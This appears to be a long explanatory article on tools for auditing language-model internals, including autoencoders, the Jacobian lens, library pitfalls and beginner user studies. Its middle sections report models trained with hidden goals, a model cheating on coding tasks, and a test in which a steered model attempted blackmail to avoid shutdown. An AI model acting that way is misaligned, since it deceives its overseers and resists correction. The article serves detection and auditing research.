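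FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation).

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The summaries alone brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and full training brought it to 0.6–0.8.

This objective doesn't reward truth or even readability, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. Reconstruction worsened only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

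They also tried NLAs on the model that secretly exploits biases in reward models, which Lindsey and colleagues had studied with attribution graphs. The model had learned of 52 such biases from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Unlike Lindsey and colleagues' transcoder, the NLA was trained only on generic text. Its explanations still mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was generic. AI agents using the NLA could identify the model's hidden goal without searching its training data.

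The researchers started the NLA from a copy of the misaligned model, so the verbaliser's own weights contained traces of the documents. Its explanations may have come partly from those weights instead of the activation. This matters little to an auditor who wants a lead, since the knowledge came from the suspect model either way. The choice of layer mattered more, because explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the reward models that connected them.

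### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, improves on the logit lens by first converting the activation into the final layer's format. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, fit it by measuring how a tiny change in each entry of an activation would change each entry of the final-layer activations, at the same position and all later ones. Mathematicians call a table of such rates of change a Jacobian. Averaging these tables over 1,000 prompts gives one matrix, *J*, for each layer. With *U* as the unembedding matrix and norm as the model's usual rescaling, the lens computes

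scores = *U* × norm(*Jh*).

If *J* left *h* unchanged, this method would be the same as the logit lens. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one context, and including later positions lets the lens detect concepts that won't appear in the model's output until several words later. The lens produces a ranked list of single tokens, not sentences.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the same reward-model case. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens, even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal, or for the misaligned model when they used the logit lens instead. A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When asked for code to check credit-card numbers, its list included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens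 showed no sign of the problem.

They also used the lens to change behaviour. In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, and it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail 13 times. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, offers a possible simpler explanation, that removing these directions stops the model from writing such words, which could itself change what it does next. The reviewer was "very impressed" by the reward-model result, but warns that training a model to have one narrow secret may make its internals represent that topic all the time; an ordinary company's loyalty might be less conspicuous.

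### Getting one for another model

| Method | What the user gets | Reported cost of making one | Ready-made versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B; 90 for Llama 3.3 70B | Downloads for several Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama models |
| Natural language autoencoder | Several short passages | 576 GPU-hours for Gemma 3 27B, after the initial training on summaries | Several models, including Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B |
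| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of tokens | About 8 GPU-hours for Qwen3.5-397B, using only four prompts | 36 models on Neuronpedia by July 2026 |

Neuronpedia has pages for NLAs and the J-lens, but its menu does not list activation oracles. In July, its largest ready-made J-lens was for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the collection includes models from the gpt-oss family. Neuronpedia added an improved version, the J++ Lens, in October. The site's smallest NLA, made by a volunteer, is for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found that this NLA worked surprisingly well for simple concepts, but could not use it to reproduce a demonstration by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in which an NLA showed that Claude Opus 4.6 had selected the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the line.

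If these collections don't include a model, the J-lens is by far the easiest tool to make for it. The reviewer's team fitted one to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts, and Anthropic's tests suggest that ten work almost as well as 1,000. A coding agent that had read the paper wrote the software fairly well, though the reviewer recommends checking the result on problems whose intermediate steps are known. An NLA requires training two full language models, and its developer has to choose a layer in advance. It is also slow to use because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes reading every position impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

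A fine-tuned assistant may not need its own oracle or NLA. Karvonen and colleagues applied every oracle to fine-tuned copies without retraining the oracle. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did the same with NLAs on 12 models fine-tuned to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The explanations contained the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the NLA the difference. This recovered the hidden word for most of their models. Both NLA tests involved a single word that fine-tuning had made important, which is probably easier to find than a mild bias in tone.

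### Fluent text with false details

A user who doubts a feature's label can check it against the passages that activated the feature, but a user who doubts an oracle's answer or an NLA's description has only the activation, which nobody can read. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that users of their method lose the ability to trace an answer to a mechanism.

The errors can be very specific. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and show the output for an announcement of a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The NLA correctly described a university event promoting Korean, but connected it to UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. A reader can catch this mistake by checking the announcement, but has no similar document for checking a claim that the model "wants to protect its maker."

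Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the input, and this rate stayed roughly level throughout training. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby positions were more likely to be true. The researchers advise users to read for themes, give more weight to repeated claims and check factual claims against the original text. This advice is based on checkable claims, and it is unknown whether it works equally well for claims about what the model believes or intends.

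The training objective may be part of the problem. The reconstructor has to identify one activation among many, and a false detail can help it do so. For a passage on Korean history, an NLA's description named a royal chronicle that the text never mentioned but that still pointed to the right subject. Deleting false claims harmed reconstruction more when the claims were related to the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection more generally. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports it with a result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

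The objection means that a high reconstruction score is poor evidence of accuracy, though the descriptions may still be useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved early in training. After that, descriptions became less informative about how Qwen3-8B solved maths problems and when a text was written, even as reconstruction continued to improve. They also had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. With this reward throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims, but mainly by becoming vague. Adding the reward only for a short final phase made claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere.

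Oracles have done worse in tests designed to catch plausible but unfounded answers. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) judged 49.4 per cent of 77 answers vague or generic. They then gave Qwen 3 32B problems that were either complete or missing a measurement, and collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in its reasoning about either kind. Because the words were the same, only the model's internal state could reveal the difference. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict whether or not the problem was complete. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information for 59 per cent of the complete problems.

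This suggests that the oracle often relied on text inversion, meaning it reconstructed the nearby words from the activation and guessed from those. A user could have made the same guess by reading the transcript. Training on 600,000 examples of predicting neighbouring words presumably encourages text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better conversational data and using activations from several layers and positions at once, but identifies the word-prediction task as having the most room for improvement.

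Text inversion can't explain everything, because in the experiment with "moon", "ship" and "snow", models hiding different words received identical prompts and the NLA's answers still differed. Bazzani and Mossing also found that Qwen3-8B inferred an author's age group or native language better from NLA descriptions than from the author's text. However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better still with the text alone. Having a strong model read the transcript is therefore an essential comparison for an auditor with access to one.

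The J-lens leaves less room for invented explanations because it applies a fixed calculation and writes no sentences. But it can name only concepts that fit into one token, its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some of its lists make no sense even to its developers. The reviewer expects false positives and considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. A commenter on the review tested whether the lens could detect a model silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-counting method scored 0.690, a smaller gap than the commenter had required in advance.

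### Checking what the words mean

One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases shows how much interpretation plain-language explanations still need. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a sum using a calculator they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. At the answer, the NLA's explanations referred to deception, and a beginner could easily have concluded that the model had planned to lie. These references did not appear any earlier, so the researchers took them as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch. They then drew an attribution graph, which showed that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied mostly on that earlier result.

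One way to test an NLA's claim in plain English is to edit its explanation, have the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into activations, and steer the model with the difference. In the rhyme example, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled.

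Suppose the newspaper's assistant is gpt-oss-20b and the editor applies the J-lens to a story about a data leak at OpenAI. The list might include "defend" and "reputation". Getting this list is quicker than searching a dictionary of features, and the editor doesn't need to know what a feature is. But the story is about a company defending its reputation, so the words may only summarise it. To check, the editor needs the list for the same story about Anthropic, and for several other pairs of stories. An editor who uses an oracle should also put the question to an ordinary copy of the model that sees only the text. Jakkli and colleagues made this comparison when they asked oracles what Chinese models were concealing about political topics, and the ordinary copy often performed just as well. The editor should test different wordings of the question too, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found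 that simple rephrasings could change an oracle's scores by ten per cent.

Even a reliable description might not answer the editor's question. Whether the assistant favours a company depends on what it would have written if the story had been about another one. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several activation-reading methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little of this information. The editor can check for favouritism by changing the company's name and running the assistant again.

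Tools that answer in plain language greatly reduce the skill needed to decode vectors, so someone with no training can now get a lead worth following. Checking that lead still takes a fair comparison, an intervention that could prove it wrong, and enough experience to doubt an answer that sounds right.

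## What goes wrong without an error message?

Most mistakes in an interpretability experiment produce a number. An auditor who patches the wrong token still gets an effect size, and one who trains a probe on the wrong layer still gets an accuracy. The fault may lie in the software or in how the auditor called it. Even when both are correct, the auditor can draw a conclusion that the number doesn't support.

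### When the library runs a slightly different model

Until version 3.0, TransformerLens ran its own reconstruction of each model. Developers could test a reconstruction by giving it and the Hugging Face original the same prompt and comparing their next-token scores. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer described getting these scores to match as one of the two main problems with adding models.

Later release notes list many corrections. TransformerLens 2.2 "greatly improves model accuracy across the board", according to Safety CLI's copy of the notes. Version 2.8.1 corrected a constant that Llama 3.1 uses to encode the positions of tokens. Anyone who had studied Llama 3.1 on an earlier version was examining a model with the wrong constant, though it presumably loaded and ran without an error message. Version 2.9 brought several models closer to the originals, and version 2.15.1 fixed Llama's position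 encoding again.

Running the original model removes this source of error, but Hugging Face also changes its own code. According to *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), layers in Llama and Qwen models used to return a tuple, a short list with the activations as its first item, so researchers' code selected the activations with `output[0]`. In version 4.54 of the Transformers library, the layers returned the activations directly, and the same expression selected the first prompt in the batch instead.

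Suppose the newspaper editor steers an assistant on 32 prompts at once by adding a direction to `output[0]`. In the old version this steers all 32 prompts, but in the new one it steers only the first, so the average effect falls to 1/32 of its true size. The code runs without an error, and the editor concludes that the direction hardly matters.

nnterp is a thin layer on top of nnsight that gives every architecture the same names and returns activations in the same form. Whenever it loads a model, it tests whether the layers' outputs have the expected shape, whether an intervention changes the model's output and whether skipping layers works properly. If the user has turned on access to attention patterns, it also tests whether each token's attention adds up to 1. These tests caught the Transformers change on the first day.

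Dumas calls nnterp's validation tests sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* gives the example of a model that transforms its attention pattern after the point where nnterp reads it. The package also warns users when they are running versions of nnsight and Transformers that its developers have not tested.

Comparing two implementations can catch errors that leave the shapes intact. Lin reports that Neuronpedia ran more than 50 models through interp-engine, other interpretability engines and Transformers, found "multiple incorrect outputs in other engines", and helped fix them. The announcement doesn't name the engines or the models, so researchers can't tell from it which published results to recheck, but they can rerun the comparison because the scripts are public.

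TransformerLens 3.0 has a similar suite, which Larson says compares each adapter's outputs with those of the Hugging Face model. The main benchmark leaves out Mamba models because it assumes a transformer's structure, but TransformerLens has 81 separate tests for them.

### Old code, new weights

An analysis written for TransformerLens 2 can give a different result in version 3 even though both versions run the model correctly. The cause is normalisation, the rescaling that a model applies to the residual stream vector before passing it to each component. GPT-2 subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their typical size, multiplies each entry by a trained weight and adds a trained bias.

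The old loader folded those trained weights into the next matrix. It also centred several matrices, shifting their values so that their outputs average zero. Neither step changes the model's probabilities, but together they change the activations and the raw scores. The new loader leaves Hugging Face's weights unchanged.

The patching experiment with the Eiffel Tower comes out the same either way, because centring shifts the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" by the same amount. The danger is in direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix to find out which token the component favoured. Suppose that, after rescaling, a component contributes (2, 1). The trained weights are (0.5, 3), and the direction for "Paris" minus "Rome" is (1, −1). The component's true effect is

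2 × 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 3 × (−1) = −2,

which favours Rome. Code written for the old loader omits the weights, because the library had already folded them into the direction and made it (0.5, −3). With the unfolded direction, that code computes 2 − 1 = 1, which favours Paris.

A researcher can catch this by checking that the contributions of all the components and biases add up to the model's actual gap between the two scores. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading restores the old processing, according to the TransformerLens migration guide. A newcomer who copies an old tutorial and changes only the loading line will not know to call it.

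### The text that reaches the model

By default, the older TransformerLens loader puts a start-of-text token before every prompt, even for models trained without one. It does this because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when nothing else in the prompt is relevant to them, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), an annotated copy of the library's code. nnsight uses the model's own tokenizer settings, which add no such token for GPT-2. The same word in a GPT-2 prompt therefore has a different position number in each library, and code that patches by position number can alter the wrong word. Counting positions from the end of the prompt avoids the problem.

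The first token position can also distort averages, since its activation often has a few enormous values that carry almost no meaning. If one entry of the activation is 1,000 at the first token and 1 everywhere else, its average is about 101 over a 10-token prompt and 51 over a 20-token prompt. An auditor who averages over whole articles might then find a direction that seems to separate articles about the assistant's maker from other articles, when it only separates short articles from long ones. Leaving out the first position and matching the articles' lengths would reveal the error.

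Assistant models also need a chat template, the markers that show where each turn begins and ends. Without it, the hidden-goal feature that Lindsey and colleagues found almost never activated, so an auditor who forgot the template could have wrongly concluded that the model had no hidden goal. Applying the template and tokenizing the result in a separate step causes a different error, which *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know* attributes to special tokens. Both steps may add a start token, in which case the model receives two.

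A single space at the end of a prompt can change the result. Cook (2025), in *Practical consequences of tokenization details*, reports an experimenter's finding that open models played chess far worse when the prompt ended in a space. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the front of the next word, so a prompt that ends in a space is unlike most of the model's training data. The same mistake could spoil the editor's forced choice between "minor" and "serious".

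Printing the prompt token by token, which TransformerLens supports with `to_str_tokens`, exposes all of these problems. The nnterp library automates a small part of the work. When a user asks it to track an answer such as "London", it includes both the version with a leading space and the version without.

### Rounding and faulty arithmetic

Many large models use the compact bfloat16 number format, which can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If a patch raises a token's score from 20 to 20.05, the format rounds it back to 20 and the effect disappears. A score of 20.07 is rounded up to 20.125, which nearly doubles the effect. Repeating the run in float32, a more precise format, shows whether a small effect is real. The older TransformerLens loader uses float32 by default, but its documentation suggests bfloat16 to users who run out of memory.

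The processor can also cause silent errors. In *MPS (Apple Silicon) backend produces silently incorrect model outputs*, TransformerLens user pbalogh describes running GPT-2 on an Apple computer's graphics processor with the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The difference between the two names' scores had the wrong sign, and no warning appeared. Pbalogh ran the same prompt on the computer's main processor as a reference. The TransformerLens documentation now mentions the problem, but the mention is easy to miss.

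### One circuit, two sets of heads

Sentences about Mary and John are also a standard test for patching. Researchers had already worked out which attention heads GPT-2 small uses to complete them, through much manual inspection. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tried to find those heads again by patching alone, varying the details of the method.

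They started from 500 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Patching requires a second, corrupted version of each sentence, and they made it in two ways:

- **Name swap:** they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which gives an ordinary sentence with the answer "John".
- **Noise:** they kept the sentence but added large random numbers to the vector for the second "John".

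For each of the model's 144 heads, they then copied the head's output from the original run into the corrupted run and measured how much the probability of "Mary" rose or fell. A head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table compares the detected heads with those in the known circuit.

| What the heads do | In the known circuit | Detected with name swap | Detected with noise |
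|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct name to the output | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Notice that a name has appeared twice | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn attention away from the repeated name | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Lower the score of the correct name | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Find what followed an earlier copy of a token | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **13** | **6** | **6** |

Each method detected six of the 13 heads, but the two sets share at most four. A researcher who used only one method would have no reason to suspect a problem. Noise missed all three heads that copy the answer. It also made one head in the first layer appear to harm performance, although the earlier study had found that this head helps by signalling the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared in the noisy runs. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on normal text, so the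 patch measures how a broken model behaves.

The choice of metric also mattered. With the name swap, measuring probability detected only one of the two heads that lower the correct name's score, while measuring the logit difference detected both. Suppose "Mary" has a probability of 0.01 in the corrupted run. A head that lowers the logit for "Mary" by 2 reduces that probability to about 0.001. The model's preference has changed a lot, but the probability has moved by less than 0.01, so the head looks unimportant.

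Zhang and Nanda recommend name swaps and logit differences, but all their variants left the circuit far from complete. They concluded that the original study's manual inspection had been necessary.

The direction of the patch also matters. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. Suppose two heads in the newspaper's assistant both carry the maker's name, and either one is enough to soften the verdict. Restoring one head brings back the whole effect, but corrupting one head changes nothing, so an editor who ran only the second test would dismiss both.

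Experienced researchers patch activations in both directions, using several prompt pairs and more than one metric. TransformerLens and nnsight run only the experiments the user writes and don't add these checks automatically.

### Findings in a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The researchers had tested so many spots that some seemed to respond by chance.

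*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. One in 20 meaningless comparisons passes that threshold, so a researcher who tests 200 directions should expect about ten false findings. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes most of them.

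A probe also predicted sentiment from the random network with some success, and that result is less likely to be due to chance. A random network still gives the word "terrible" much the same vector each time it occurs, so a probe can learn to associate that vector with bad reviews even if the network itself has learned nothing.

Sparse autoencoders can also produce plausible features from a model whose weights are random. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and score the labels. In the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained ones. When the researchers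 gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. A consistent vector for each token was apparently enough to produce features with good labels.

Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The editor might well find a feature that responds only to the token "OpenAI" even in a copy of the assistant with random weights. A feature that also responds to "the maker of ChatGPT" is better evidence that the model has learned something about the company.

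Researchers can also randomise the dictionary and keep the trained model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with either the encoder's or the decoder's directions fixed at random values. In a milder version, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These baselines scored 0.87 for how well labels described the features and 0.69 for detecting concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal dictionaries.

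The milder version is not fully random, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can get 36 per cent of its squared length from training. But the narrow gap still supports Chanin's doubts about label scores.

These controls are becoming easier to run, but the user still has to decide to run them. TransformerLens can create a model with random weights, and the Pythia developers published copies of their models from before training began. Korznikov and colleagues offer their baselines as a standard protocol. Each of their dictionaries took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, so adding all three baselines for a single layer would take about 36 GPU-hours.

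### Steering with too much force

If the editor adds a large enough vector to an activation, the reply will change, whatever the vector's direction. Suppose the activation has a length of 100 and the editor adds a vector of length 300 at right angles to it. The result has a length of √(100² + 300²), or about 316. The next component rescales it to a standard size, which reduces everything the activation held about the article to 100/316, or 32 per cent, of its usual strength. If the assistant then stops calling a leak "minor", the reason may be that the information about the article has become too weak to use.

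The editor should use several random directions of the same length as controls, because any single one might have an unusually large or small effect. If the chosen direction has a bigger effect than all of 19 random ones, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. The editor should also steer with the chosen direction on unrelated questions, since a vector that damages the model will probably make those answers worse too. None of the libraries appears to run either comparison by default.

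Random directions can do well even in careful tests. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their dictionaries on editing facts, such as which country Paris is in. The baselines with random parts scored 0.73, and the normal dictionaries scored 0.72. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the dictionary found the direction the model uses.

### Finding nothing

To measure how many features a dictionary misses, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. The most common feature could be active about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 316,000. They trained four sparse autoencoder designs, each with exactly 3,200 features.

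The TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries all explained 71 per cent of the variance, which would usually count as good reconstruction. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the known features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. A loyalty that appears only when someone accuses the company of wrongdoing would probably be among the rare features that such dictionaries miss.

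The ranking of designs is less certain than the general result. Matryoshka dictionaries did best in SynthSAEBench, where some features implied others. That structure suits a design that nests general concepts inside its dictionary. The features in Korznikov and colleagues' data were independent, and nobody knows which set of artificial features is closer to those in a real language model.

A careful auditor tests the method on a case with a known answer before interpreting a null result. The editor could fine-tune a copy of the assistant to favour OpenAI and run the same search on it. If the search misses the planted loyalty, then finding none in the original is very little evidence that none exists. Neuronpedia announced that SAELens now includes SynthSAEBench, which lets developers run this kind of test on a dictionary design. The benchmark doesn't test whether a particular dictionary would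 reveal a particular loyalty.

### Which checks can software run?

Most of these controls are mechanical, which is a good reason to build them into the libraries. A steering function could test 19 random directions alongside the user's and report where the user's ranks. A patching function could patch in both directions and report several metrics. The main drawback would be the extra computing time, and beginners would benefit even without knowing why the controls matter. Developers have already built in checks for several software errors, but for hardly any errors of inference.

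| Error | Symptom | Control | Does a library run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reimplementation differs from the original | Plausible text, slightly wrong scores | Compare next-token scores with Hugging Face's | Yes, in the developers' tests for TransformerLens 3.0 and interp-engine |
| An update changes the form of a layer's output | Effects shrink or vanish | Check shapes and test an intervention | Yes, nnterp does so on loading |
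| Old code expects folded weights | Contributions do not add up | Compare their sum with the real score gap | No, but one call restores the old weights |
| Wrong start token, template or spacing | Patch hits the wrong word, or a behaviour disappears | Print the tokens | Mostly no; nnterp tracks answers with and without a space |
| Rounding or a faulty processor | Small effects vanish, or signs reverse | Repeat in float32 on another processor | No |
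| Result depends on the prompt pair or metric | Different heads seem important | Vary the pairs, metric and direction of patching | No |
| Finding also appears in a random network | Convincing labels, accurate probes | Repeat with random weights | No, but TransformerLens can create the network |
| Steering is too strong | Any direction changes the reply | Random directions of equal length | No |
| Method misses what is there | No effect, or no feature | Test on a known case | Only for dictionary designs, with SynthSAEBench |

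The upper rows were easier to automate because they have a correct answer. The library's scores should match Hugging Face's. For errors of inference, the right comparison depends on what the user wants to claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists alternatives to randomising the whole network, including randomising one block, rotating the activations and using a partly trained copy. Each tests a different explanation of the finding.

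If a future library automatically compared every finding with a random network, the editor's "OpenAI" direction might pass easily, because the trained assistant encodes far more information about the company than a random network does. To find out whether the company instilled a loyalty when it turned the base model into an assistant, the editor should instead compare the assistant with the base model. The library could run that test just as easily, but the editor would have to know to ask for it.

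## What happens when beginners use these tools?

Few researchers have tested interpretability tools on people outside the field. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran a user study of ConceptViz, an interface for finding and checking SAE features, but they built it for interpretability researchers. The fullest evidence on beginners comes from PatchLens, the browser tool for the logit lens and activation patching. Lincroft and colleagues watched one group of beginners before designing it, tested an early version with a second group, and then compared the finished tool with an established one.

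### Thirteen philosophers and a notebook

The 13 philosophy graduate students in the first group were attending a summer school on AI, and most had only used language models as chatbots. They followed a tutorial in a programming notebook, which ran the logit lens on Llama-3.1-8B through NDIF's remote servers. They then explored a question of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found signs of interesting behaviour.

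To find out whether gender stereotypes appear in a model's middle layers, one student wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Auditors hope to find leads like this, where an association appears inside the model but not in its answer. But the student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

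That doubt was justified, because "steward" might be the first token of "stewardess", which would fit the stereotype, or just another word related to aeroplanes. To find out, the student could have reversed the pairs ("woman: man, queen: king, actress: actor, pilot:") to see whether "steward" still appeared, then tried a dozen other occupations. These checks don't require advanced programming, but the student would have to think of them. Another student did produce many variants of a prompt, but ended up with more graphs than anyone could look through.

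Ten of the 13 students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual way to display logit lens results, and the group struggled to connect the coloured squares in the notebook to the residual stream. They were also confused to find that a model predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, not only at the end. Several doubted that the method applied to their questions, because the workshop used a base model and they had assistants in mind.

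When the researchers asked students what they thought of the techniques, several had no opinion or said they trusted the logit lens because of their conversations with the instructors, not because of anything in its output. Some students became less confident that they could explain how a language model produces text. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this drop as a healthy correction, because these students had been the most confident at the start.

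### From code to drag and drop

PatchLens requires no programming. It shows a prompt as a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the word that the logit lens gives for that activation, and clicking it lists the ten closest tokens. To patch, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto the same layer of another's, and a third grid shows the patched run. A user can run the Eiffel Tower experiment on a 70-billion-parameter model with one drag of the mouse, instead of the roughly 20 lines of code it takes in nnsight.

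Ten philosophy students from a later summer school spent two hours with the first version. Nine of them filled in the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and their average was 51.9, below the usual benchmark of 68. The students could not navigate the tool without outside help, and several had forgotten the difference between the logit lens and patching, which an instructor had explained at the start. Lincroft and colleagues responded by moving the guidance into the tool.

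Two of the ten lost confidence in PatchLens after it gave misleading output for prompts that ended in a space. Their distrust was justified because this was a bug, and the software now handles the spaces automatically. But they could not have told from the screen whether the tool, the prompt or the model was at fault.

### A comparison with 61 beginners

For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI but were at least moderately interested in how it works. They analysed results from 61 participants, of whom 32 had been randomly assigned to a guided tutorial in PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular website that illustrates the parts of a transformer with a live copy of GPT-2. The session took about an hour.

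Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing would average 3.25 correct answers. The PatchLens group averaged 7.44 and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. The study had too few participants to reliably detect a gap smaller than 2.2 questions. The results therefore do not show whether Transformer Explainer taught people more, but they make it unlikely that PatchLens did so by any useful margin.

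The questions may have been slightly unfair to PatchLens. A quarter of the gap came from one question whose answers all mentioned the model's weights, a term that Transformer Explainer uses and the PatchLens tutorial avoids. But the PatchLens group also did poorly on the difference between a model being confident and being correct, which matters to auditors. One question on this topic asked what a model's explanation of its own answer is. The correct choice was newly generated text, not a record of the steps the model took. An auditor who got this wrong might ask an assistant whether it favours its maker and believe the reply.

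The two groups rated their own understanding about equally, at 3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer, although the PatchLens group had answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly and the other group 67 per cent. When Lincroft and colleagues put the ratings and scores on the same scale, the PatchLens group overrated itself on six of nine topics and the other group on one. Converting a five-point rating into a percentage is rather arbitrary, so the comparison between the groups is more informative than the exact counts.

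PatchLens got many more people to experiment. Twenty-one of its 32 users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. This is partly because Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded, while PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt. The tutorial also seems to have mattered, since many of the prompts resembled its lessons. One lesson had the model complete a sentence about a favourite colour that the user had supposedly mentioned before, which showed that the model has no information about the user beyond what is in the prompt. Users wrote their own versions about pets and their mother's name. Twelve people wrote factual prompts like the landmark examples, and 14 made up arithmetic patterns after a lesson on them.

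Beginners copied the form of a question and changed its content, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to teach auditing. If a tutorial showed the same news story with two different company names, its users might well write similar pairs about other companies and scandals. They would still depend on the tutorial's comparison being sound.

PatchLens users also found the session less demanding, with a median rating of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 8 for Transformer Explainer. PatchLens scored 59.1 for usability, which was better than in the pilot, but both tools fell below the benchmark of 68. About a third of PatchLens users had trouble operating the interface, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. One person spent a long time dragging cells from grid to grid and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work". Jargon or missing background knowledge drew complaints from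 45 per cent of Transformer Explainer users and about a tenth of PatchLens users.

The study shows that people without training can run these methods on a large model within an hour, but it provides little evidence about auditing. No model in it had a hidden objective, and none of the 13 questions covered what a patch does or doesn't prove. The two tools also taught different material with different models, so it is unclear which feature of PatchLens led people to write their own prompts. By chance, the Transformer Explainer group also started out more interested in learning about AI. Lincroft and colleagues tested knowledge only once, immediately after the session, so they could not measure how much anyone had learned or would remember.

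### When a patch does nothing

From the workshop and earlier research, Lincroft and colleagues drew five challenges for anyone adapting interpretability tools for beginners.

| Challenge | Response in PatchLens |
|---|---|
| Activations have no readable form, and the usual charts assume practice | Shows words in a grid laid out like the model |
| An intervention is only one part of an experiment | Supplies the hypothesis and the interpretation in the first lessons |
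| An informative null result looks like a malfunction | Uses only prompts that the developers have checked |
| A result does not show its own limits | Puts an explanation of each method's scope beside its output |
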